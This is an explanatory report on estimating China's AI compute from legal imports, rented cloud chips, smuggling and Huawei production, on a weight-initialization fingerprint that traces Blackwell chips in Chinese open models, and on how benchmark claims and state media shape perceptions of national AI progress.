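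Legal imports are the easiest part to estimate, although this has become harder since the United States allowed sales of the H200. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. But Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. Nvidia's sales figures don't show how many are in the mainland, because Chinese officials made buyers keep most of their H200s elsewhere.

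Estimates of rented compute vary the most. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the 16 million H100-equivalents held by the main American cloud companies, considers how much American laboratories rent, and concludes that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that in August 2026 the US government was still working out how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad. The licensing rule of November 2026 should give officials better records, but only of arrangements above its threshold.

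Analysts also disagree about how useful rented chips are. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could train large models on them, because of network delays. A reader replied that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a more likely obstacle. The reader is probably right, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other rather than with the company's offices in China.

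Two other figures offer a rough check. ChinaTalk published a second estimate a day later, based on the compute that China's AI industry would need to train and run its models. It also came to about 2.8 million, though its author said it involved a lot of guesswork. Another reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit, so this equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit and 0.8 million if it is for 8-bit, compared with ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

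The Institute for Progress put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026, about 1 million of them rented abroad, and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews. That leaves about 3.6 million inside China, twice ChinaTalk's figure from about half a year earlier.

### Estimating what nobody declares

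Analysts have no published sales figures for smuggled chips, so they extrapolate from known cases. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, is the most detailed attempt. It combines two methods and estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

It first counted the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted on the way to their declared buyers, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, and reached about 530,000. For the second method, it multiplied the likely number of vendors in China by the number of chips each might sell. In 2024, for example, it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.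 This gave about 700,000.

The detection rate is mostly a guess. If 100,000 smuggled chips have been detected, a detection rate of 80% means that smugglers moved 125,000, while a rate of 10% means they moved a million. Epoch AI considered rates from 10% to 80% and chose a central estimate of 25%, partly because investigators catch about that share of tax evasion. However, smuggling servers worth millions of dollars may be easier or harder to detect than tax evasion.

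A single case can also change an estimate. When American prosecutors accused people at the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, ChinaTalk raised its central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Supermicro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of cases. Grunewald cites a later report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than all the chips on Epoch AI's list. However, the report relied on two people who know the executive, and some of the chips may already be on the list.

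Analysts also have to guess which chips the smugglers moved. Epoch AI's estimate is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 47% higher in computing power, because Epoch AI assumes more of the chips were Blackwells. A Blackwell B200 counts as about two and a half H100s.

The three estimates broadly agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because two of them draw on the third. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk started from this figure, and Epoch AI took much of its second method from the same paper.

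Trade records provide more independent evidence. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in Epoch AI's two largest cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. But countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

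Outsiders have traced far fewer chips one by one. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched about six months of Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports criminal charges over 917 smuggled servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips at eight per server.

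### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed buys Nvidia servers, installs them in Southeast Asia and rents them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American rules generally allowed this at the time, as long as the owner of the chips wasn't Chinese. Between 2023 and November 2025 Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found equipment containing about 86,000 of the chips, but could not find the other 50,000.

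Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, according to Grunewald, but it didn't say how many it had found. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had counted every one. However, Nvidia had told US officials that it visited eight data centre operators, and two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

Megaspeed denies smuggling. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Investigators can demand records that neither company has published, so their findings should be more reliable than either company's count.

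Nvidia's two statements can both be true, because an audit only shows where the chips are when the inspectors visit. The 50,000 chips could have been in storage all along, or somebody could have moved them between visits. To rule this out, inspectors would have to check serial numbers at every site at about the same time. If the chips were in storage, it would be unclear why a rental company had bought so many that it wasn't renting out.

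Megaspeed's imports are also in dispute. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that large imports continued afterwards. These later imports could have come from another supplier. Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed reportedly also bought from Aivres, which sells servers containing Nvidia chips.

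The location of the missing chips affects estimates of smuggling more than it affects China's total. The chips count as smuggled if they are in China, and as rented if they are in Southeast Asia and Megaspeed rents them to Chinese companies. Chinese developers can use them either way, but the United States could more easily cut off access to chips in Southeast Asia. Without Megaspeed, the cases on Epoch AI's list would total about 171,000 H100-equivalents instead of about 282,000, although Epoch's model already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips had reached China.

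### What DeepSeek's 2,048 chips measure

DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. In early 2025, after the success of its R1 model, others claimed that the company had about 50,000 Hopper chips. The first figure covers a single training run and the second covers the company's whole stock, though people often treated them as conflicting estimates of the same thing.

A developer with 50,000 chips could use 2,048 of them, or about 4%, for one run. It would need others for experiments, failed runs, new models and answering users' questions. DeepSeek could therefore have told the truth about V3 and still had far more than 2,048 chips. The 50,000 figure is unconfirmed, though, because DeepSeek has not published an inventory.

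DeepSeek's history makes a large stock plausible. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes how High-Flyer, the investment fund that owns DeepSeek, went from one AI chip to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. The fund later spent roughly $180 million on two data centres. At that time only four other Chinese companies, all large technology companies, had as many chips.

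Even a confirmed total of 50,000 Hopper chips would not by itself prove smuggling or establish how much computing power China has from them. Hopper includes the H100, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China, and the H800 and H20, which it could sell there for a time. Computing power depends on the mix, since 50,000 H800s count as 50,000 H100-equivalents and 50,000 H20s as only about 7,500.

DeepSeek had good reasons to publicise the small number, which made its engineers look efficient and drew attention away from how it had got the rest of its chips. Its American competitors had reason to prefer the large one, because investors were questioning their high spending. Advocates of tighter export controls could use either figure, since a large stock might indicate smuggling and a small one might mean that a chip shortage was holding DeepSeek back.

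### How many chips does Huawei make?

US officials estimated that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used a deliberately high figure of 800,000, which it called double the highest public estimate, implying that the highest estimate was about 400,000. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, counts about 1.25 million Huawei Ascend chips since the start of 2024, made up of 600,000 of the 910B and 650,000 of the more powerful 910C.

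If Huawei made only 200,000 chips in 2025, more than a million of ChinaTalk's 1.25 million would have to come from 2024 and the first months of 2026, which seems unlikely. The estimates may disagree because some measure what Chinese factories can make and others measure what Huawei can ship. An Ascend chip needs dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's output is limited by whichever is scarcer, including any parts it has stockpiled. If it had stockpiled foreign-made dies and memory, it could ship more chips than Chinese factories could supply parts for, until the stock ran out. Estimates based only on Chinese factories would then be too low, and projections based on Huawei's shipments would be too high for later years. Counting dies instead of chips can also make an estimate up to twice as high, because each 910C combines two dies.

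Estimates for 2026 mostly compare computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, a recent Blackwell chip, compared with 6.89 million for the United States, according to David Feith's essay for the Hudson Institute. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, according to ServerNews, and considers memory the main bottleneck. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates a similar share, 4%, even if Huawei makes two million chips.

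The dispute over Huawei's output barely affects the comparison with Nvidia. If Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, it produced about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia, and if it made 200,000, about 1%. The dispute matters much more for estimates of the compute inside China, because Huawei's Ascend chips make up almost 40% of ChinaTalk's estimate. Huawei said in February 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. This is compatible with Huawei's low global share, because the US and Chinese governments had both restricted Nvidia's sales there.

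Huawei's production is also too small to explain why the Institute for Progress estimated twice as much compute inside China as ChinaTalk did. If a B300 counts as two and a half H100s, as a B200 does, Huawei's output for all of 2026 is between 155,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents, but the two estimates differ by about 1.8 million. Other Chinese chipmakers, legal imports, smuggling or a different way of counting must account for the rest.

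### Do smuggled and rented chips make up almost half?

Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's central figures give a similar share, 52%. That share falls to 32% if smuggled and rented chips are at the low ends of ChinaTalk's ranges and the other two sources of compute are at the high ends, and it rises to 77% in the opposite case. Both extremes are unlikely, but "almost half" could easily be wrong by ten percentage points or more.

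Rented chips make up about 22% of the Institute for Progress's total of 4.6 million. For rented and smuggled chips together to reach almost half, smuggled chips would have to come to more than a million H100-equivalents. That is well above Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2025 but within its range, and smugglers have had most of another year since then to bring in more.

Nvidia, by contrast, called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. An Israeli security firm had just identified 32 restricted Nvidia chips on the network of a Chinese state-owned company, though it could not tell where the chips were. A year earlier, Nvidia had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", the Financial Times reported in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled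 to China after Trump export controls*. The newspaper had seen contracts suggesting that Chinese distributors sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips in three months.

The phrase "a drop in the bucket" is easier to defend than the earlier denial. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled are about 3% of the world's AI compute, which a company that sells worldwide could reasonably call small, but they are about a third of the compute in China. Nvidia also says that data centres built from smuggled chips are a bad investment, and ChinaTalk agrees that a lack of official repairs may make large clusters of them less useful. A smuggled chip may therefore be worth less to its owner than one bought legally.

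Recent reporting has made it harder to dismiss smuggling altogether. Bloomberg found evidence that a network of Chinese companies linked to a Megaspeed executive had smuggled Nvidia chips, some of them for a data centre in Shanghai (Moon, *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*, 2026). Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said it had shipped a server with banned Nvidia chips to Malaysia that was found in Shanghai (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026). Researchers have also reported traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models (Outlook India, *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*, 2026). Chinese financing documents suggest that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, which Moonshot disputes.

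Most of those who publish estimates have a stake in the answer. When he wrote the CNAS paper, Grunewald worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which has called for closer checks on who rents advanced chips. His co-author, Tim Fist, directed technology policy at the Institute for Progress, which wants tighter limits on smuggling, cloud access and legal sales. High estimates of smuggling and renting strengthen the case for these policies. ChinaTalk wants cloud companies to be required to identify their customers. Epoch AI's study doesn't recommend a policy, but Grunewald and Fist were among those who commented on it.

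Nvidia benefits from low estimates of smuggling, because evidence of smuggling encourages Congress to restrict its sales. The company also benefits from high estimates of Huawei's output, which make a ban on Nvidia chips look pointless. American officials and the Council on Foreign Relations defend the export controls, so low estimates of Huawei's output suit them. These interests are a reason to prefer estimates that outsiders can check, though they don't make any estimate wrong. CNAS and ChinaTalk published the code behind their simulations, so anyone can change the assumptions, but Nvidia has not published its count of Megaspeed's chips.

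### Who is hiding the chips?

Companies and individuals did most of the hiding that investigators have documented, and they had reason to do it without instruction from Beijing. Exporters who break American rules risk prison, and a buyer who gets caught may lose its supplier. Selling the chips inside China is legal, according to Epoch AI, so smugglers mainly need to keep American officials and manufacturers from learning where the chips are going, which they do by buying through little-known companies. In the Moonshot case, according to Grunewald, the disputed documents list a drone company as the owner of the servers and a subsidiary of an online alcohol shop as the seller. A count based on Nvidia's customers would miss such chips.

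Chinese companies may have a reason to hide American chips from Beijing as well as Washington, because the Chinese government has reportedly told them to stop buying Nvidia's.

There is some evidence that the Chinese state was involved in acquiring restricted chips. Most of the buyers that C4ADS identified have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, and *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports purchases by universities under American sanctions. This is evidence of state use, the middle grade, but not of an order to hide anything. The sellers bundled the chips into larger contracts, but C4ADS found the purchases in Chinese government records. A government trying to keep the purchases secret would probably not have left those records open.

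The Megaspeed case could provide stronger evidence of state involvement. US officials suspect one of its executives of spying for China, and Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026) quotes an opinion from CNN's reporting that Megaspeed looks like part of a state-sponsored network. If prosecutors proved this, it would link the state to both the purchases and the concealment. This is still a suspicion, and no public order or official statement shows that Beijing has told companies to hide how many chips they hold.

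American companies also withhold relevant figures, usually for commercial reasons. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. Rented chips are the largest of the four sources in ChinaTalk's estimate and have the widest range, so the providers' figures might narrow the estimate more than uncovering another smuggling operation would.

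## What can a released model reveal about the chips behind it?

A published model may reveal which chips a company uses, even if the company won't say. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 12, 2026), former OpenAI researcher Will DePue reported that six open-weight models from four Chinese companies contain traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Exporting these chips to China requires an American licence, and nobody has reported one. DePue worked only from the models' published weights (their numerical parameters), so his evidence doesn't depend on leaks or trade records.

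### How a chip leaves a trace

Every weight needs a starting value before training begins. PyTorch, the software most developers use to build models, takes these values from a pseudorandom number generator. The generator's output looks random, but a number called the seed determines all of it. The same seed and settings always produce the same values, which lets engineers repeat an experiment.

A large model has billions of weights, so the chip splits the job among many threads, which are sequences of calculations that run side by side. Each thread produces its own series of numbers and places them among the weights at regular intervals, which depend on the number of threads. The table shows this for two toy chips, one with three threads and one with four. B2 is the second number from thread B.

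| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three threads** | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| **Four threads** | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

Both chips use the same seed, but their values first differ at the fourth weight. On real chips, the number of threads depends on the number of processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) reports that PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per core for a large enough block of weights. The Hopper chips in the study (the H100, H200 and H800) have 132 cores, so they use 270,336 threads. Blackwell's B200 and B300 have 148 cores and use 303,104 threads, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152 cores and use 311,296.

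Training changes most of the weights but leaves some traces of their starting values. Weights for symbols that never appear in the training data stay almost exactly as they started, and others keep a faint statistical relationship to their starting values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the one that best reproduced these traces. He then tested that combination, unchanged, on weights he had kept out of the search.

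### Four companies that moved to Blackwell

| Company | Earlier model matching Hopper | Models matching Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash, 148 cores, and V4-Pro, 152 cores (April 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and K3.1-Pro (November 2026), both 152 cores |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3, 148 cores (June 2026) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash, 152 cores (October 2026) |

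The six models probably come from five training runs, because K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with extra training. Moonshot's change of hardware is visible in Kimi K2.7-Code, which the company posted six weeks before K3. That model is built on weights from the Hopper period, but a small part of it matches the B200 or B300.

Not every developer made the switch. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun match Nvidia's Hopper chips. Meituan, a delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia trace in it.

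These companies may still use Blackwell chips for other work, such as training models they haven't published or serving users. Alibaba, for example, has kept its largest Qwen model closed, so nobody outside can examine its weights. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans after Washington announced its rule on remote access. Both therefore seem to need more of the restricted hardware than they have, whatever they used for their published models.

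A Hopper match is also less informative than a Blackwell match, because the H800, the H100 and the H200 leave the same trace. The method therefore can't show whether DeepSeek's older chips included smuggled H100s as well as H800s.

### How good is the match?

DePue measured each match in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds what unrelated numbers would typically produce. A result of 5 sigma is usually convincing, but in six trillion attempts about 1.7 million would reach it by luck. Unemployment Labs estimates that the best match produced by luck in a search of this size would be about 8 sigma. The best match for each of the six models is at least 49 sigma, and one reaches 1,385. The weakest single test in the study reaches 20 sigma.

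Luck is therefore not a realistic explanation. But a high sigma doesn't prove that DePue has matched each layout to the right chip, so he also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used. Its results matched what they had said every time. A method that was wrong one time in ten would still have about an 8% chance of getting all 24 right, so this test alone doesn't rule out occasional mistakes. One of the most useful cases is Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, because its technical report lists the GB200 for one phase of training and the method found 152 cores, as it did for Kimi K3.

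There are few such test cases because developers seldom say what hardware they trained on. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found this by looking for hardware information on the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's platform.

DePue also used physical chips to try to recreate the starting weights of two models. The Russian security news site SecurityLab (2026) reports that a B300 running standard PyTorch reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost perfectly, 445 of them bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. Only 13 usable rows had survived in Kimi K3, and a GB200 reproduced all of them.

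The study identifies one alternative explanation, the MI300X chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. Engineers can set the MI300X to use 148 or 152 of its processing units, and DePue confirmed that it then produces the same layouts. To tell the two companies' chips apart, he looked at tiny differences in how they carry out one calculation. In V4-Flash he found 377 values for which the chips give different results. According to Owen, the published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of these cases and AMD's in none.

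The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. AMD chips are still an unlikely explanation for them, because a company would have had to set up an entire cluster in an unusual way. That explanation would also do little to help a company accused of using restricted hardware, since the MI300X also needs an American licence for export to China.

### How many chips did each model need?

DePue estimated the size of each training run from the amount of arithmetic involved. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Two of the six operations produce the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to correct the weights. Only active parameters count because many large models use just part of their network for any one token. The formula is:

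**chips = (6 × active parameters × training tokens) ÷ (operations per second per chip × 35% × length of the run in seconds)**

The 35% allows for the time that chips spend waiting for data or for each other.

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of estimating chip numbers from a model because DeepSeek disclosed the figures. Its technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H800 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 3.5 × 10¹⁴ at 35% utilization. At that rate, one chip would have needed 9.4 billion seconds, or about 300 years. Finishing in 54 days would take about 2,000 chips and finishing in 44 days about 2,500, which is the range Unemployment Labs gives. DeepSeek said it used 2,048.

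This is encouraging, but DePue could see the right answer in advance, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. DeepSeek did much of the computation in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the chip's rated speed is twice as high. Using that speed with the same 35% would halve the estimate.

The inputs are also less certain for most of the newer models. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints*, a software vendor's summary, says DeepSeek disclosed how many tokens it used for V4, but DePue had to estimate the number for the other companies. If the true number of tokens is twice his estimate, the number of chips also doubles. DePue's best estimates run from 500–600 Blackwells for MiniMax-M3 to 2,000–3,000 for Kimi K3, usually over two to three months. The full range for K3 is 1,000 to 8,000. SecurityLab reported a higher estimate of about 4,500 for K3, possibly from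 an earlier version of the study, and said DePue considered the chip counts unreliable.

The largest of these clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million at about $70,000 per chip. DePue derived the per-chip price from a Wall Street Journal report that roughly 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance's use in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion.

His best estimates for the five runs add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 Blackwells. If each counts as two and a half H100s, the total is less than 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute. The study therefore provides little evidence of how many chips China has, especially as it covers only the final training runs.

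### What the trace doesn't show

The trace shows which kind of chip created a model's starting weights, but the developer could have trained the model on other chips, or on a mixture. It would be natural to create the weights and train the model on the same cluster, and Unemployment Labs says the trace supports the conclusion that this happened but doesn't prove it. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* went further, describing the study as strong evidence that Blackwell chips were used for training.

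The trace also doesn't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. When these companies built their models, American rules generally let them rent restricted chips abroad. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), described chips that sit legally in Malaysia "while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". The chips could even have been in America, since Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026).

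Evidence of where the chips are has to come from sources other than the model. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, which points to renting. For DeepSeek, the main allegation is smuggling. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that the company was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips. According to the report, smugglers had taken the equipment apart overseas and brought it into China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which it said "seems far-fetched".

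DePue's results make part of that report more credible. DeepSeek's next major model matches Blackwell, and his best estimates for its two versions total 3,000 to 4,000 chips. The results don't support the rest of the report, because rented chips would have left the same trace.

Nvidia has since moved away from denying that smuggling happens. On December 1, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted under oath in a closed-door session that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Serrano (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s Denials About Nvidia Chip Smuggling Come Back to Haunt Him*, attributes this account to the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Huang reportedly gave few details, so his admission doesn't explain how DeepSeek or anyone else on DePue's list got access to Blackwells.

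Nobody had independently confirmed all of the findings by November 16, according to SecurityLab. DePue used to work for a competitor of these companies, which is a reason to want confirmation. But he published his code and samples of the weights, and anyone can download the models, so other researchers can check much of the work.

### Were the companies hiding their chips?

Most developers don't name their chips, so a developer's silence is weak evidence that it is hiding them. It is stronger evidence when a company used to name its chips and then stopped. DeepSeek disclosed that it used H800s for V3, and Moonshot did the same for Kimi K2 and K2.5, but DePue's table records no such disclosure for their Blackwell models. This is consistent with concealment, although both companies could have had other reasons to publish less. MiniMax and Ant Group don't fit this pattern, because the table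 shows no disclosure even for their Hopper models.

DeepSeek had also optimised V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which made a more convenient story, and much of the attention at the model's release went to this break with Nvidia. A company can create a model on Nvidia chips and then adapt it to run on Huawei's, so the trace doesn't contradict anything DeepSeek said. But a reader who took V4 as evidence that Chinese developers no longer needed Nvidia would have been wrong.

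None of this shows that the Chinese government told anyone to keep quiet. The companies had their own reasons to hide American chips from both the Chinese and American governments, which can inspect published weights equally easily.

### A new cost of open release

DeepSeek released V4 in April, and DePue published his method in November. A developer that publishes weights therefore exposes them to any method of analysis invented later. A company that only sells access to its model keeps the weights, so outsiders cannot search them this way.

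This gives Chinese developers who use restricted chips a new reason to keep their best models closed. That reason became stronger on November 19, when the rule on remote access took effect. The rule applies above a threshold equivalent to fewer than 570 Blackwells, and DePue's best estimates put at least four of the five runs over that threshold. The study is unlikely to have prompted the rule, since it came out just a week before.

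Releasing a model's weights reveals more sensitive information about a Chinese company than about an American one. The method works equally well on American open models, as Nemotron-3 Ultra shows, but an American company has nothing to fear from a trace of Blackwell chips.

If Chinese companies respond by withholding the models they train on Blackwell, the remaining open models will mostly be consistent with training on Hopper or Chinese chips. An analyst who relied on published weights would then wrongly conclude that Chinese developers had stopped using Blackwell.

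## How do state media and benchmark claims shape a country's AI reputation?

Governments, investors and the public judge a country's AI mostly by test scores and news coverage. Developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, and choose which results to publish and which rivals to compare against. State media and official accounts may then present the scores as a national achievement, and social media users and foreign journalists spread the claim further.

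### From a test score to a headline

In June 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2. It described the model's coding ability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8", two of Anthropic's public models. Security researchers then told the Wall Street Journal that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in some bug-finding tasks. By the end of the month, ChinaTechNews had reported this under the headline *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), though the article added that the model still trailed Anthropic and OpenAI in other areas.

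The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, examined GLM-5.2 soon afterwards. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 21% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, against 57% for Mythos Preview. Both findings can be true, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. But the headline claimed much more than the researchers had found, and the exaggeration did not require any involvement from the Chinese government.

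Chinese state media make broader claims. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the lowest on record. A percentage like this means little without the scale behind it. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank SCSP, cites Epoch AI scores of 158 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a gap of 3%. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap of 37%. The two comparisons cover different models, but the percentages also depend on where each scale sets its zero point, which is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every CAISI score would cut the 37% gap to 20% without changing anything about the models.

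Rankings also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026, shortly after its release, but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Most of the coverage came at the launch, when the model ranked highest.

### Who promoted DeepSeek?

Graphika, a New York company that monitors social media, reported in January 2025 that Chinese state and state-linked accounts, including those of diplomats, embassies and state media, had celebrated DeepSeek's R1 model as a threat to American dominance. The accounts posted on X, Facebook and Instagram, and on the Chinese services Toutiao and Weibo. Graphika also found a pro-China video on a YouTube channel that behaved like those in Shadow Play, a coordinated network of at least 30 channels that Australian researchers had identified in 2023.

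*Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout*, a Reuters story carried by Business Recorder, reports that discussion on X comparing DeepSeek with ChatGPT rose slightly right after the release on January 20, then much more from Friday, January 24, through the weekend. Nvidia's shares collapsed the following Monday.

Graphika's findings are good evidence that the Chinese state used R1's success, since embassies and state media speak for it, but weak evidence that these outlets and embassies caused the excitement. The rise Graphika measured was in all discussion on X, much of which could have come from engineers and investors with no link to China. Neither Graphika's public notice nor the Reuters story gives the number of state-linked accounts or the size of their audience. Graphika also sells a service that monitors Chinese state influence, so it benefits when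 such campaigns look important.

Cyabra, which sells tools for detecting fake accounts, counted 3,388 fake profiles promoting DeepSeek and estimated that 15% of the profiles discussing the company on X were fake, twice the usual share. But it attributed only 2,158 posts and comments to the fake profiles, an average of less than one each. It also considered it significant that 44.7% of the fake profiles were created in 2024, although R1 came out in 2025. Because the profiles behaved like Chinese bot networks, Cyabra suggested that the Chinese government might be involved, but this similarity is weaker evidence of government involvement than a post from an embassy.

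A newer social media campaign targeted the other country's progress instead. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that people it linked to a Chinese government contractor had used ChatGPT to make comic strips about electricity prices and the power grid. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the comics on X with links to genuine news about American data centres, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). OpenAI could see the users' requests to ChatGPT, which outside researchers can't. But it also needs data centres, so it has an interest in making opposition to them look foreign. Its investigator nevertheless said that the debate over data centres predated the campaign, which had attracted little attention.

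Promotion can also be commercial. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) mentions that when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, users on X alleged that somebody had paid influencers to praise it. If the allegation is true, the simplest explanation is that a company was looking for customers.

### How an accurate score can mislead

A developer can give a false impression with accurate scores by choosing which ones to publish. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. If Moonshot had shown only those 12, K3 would have looked like the best model in the world.

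Models also learn from internet text, which includes the questions and answers of many public benchmarks. A model trained on a question may reproduce the answer without being able to solve a new question of the same kind. Testers can avoid this by keeping their questions or answers private. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, changed its main index in October so that private questions or answers make up 60% of it, a majority for the first time.

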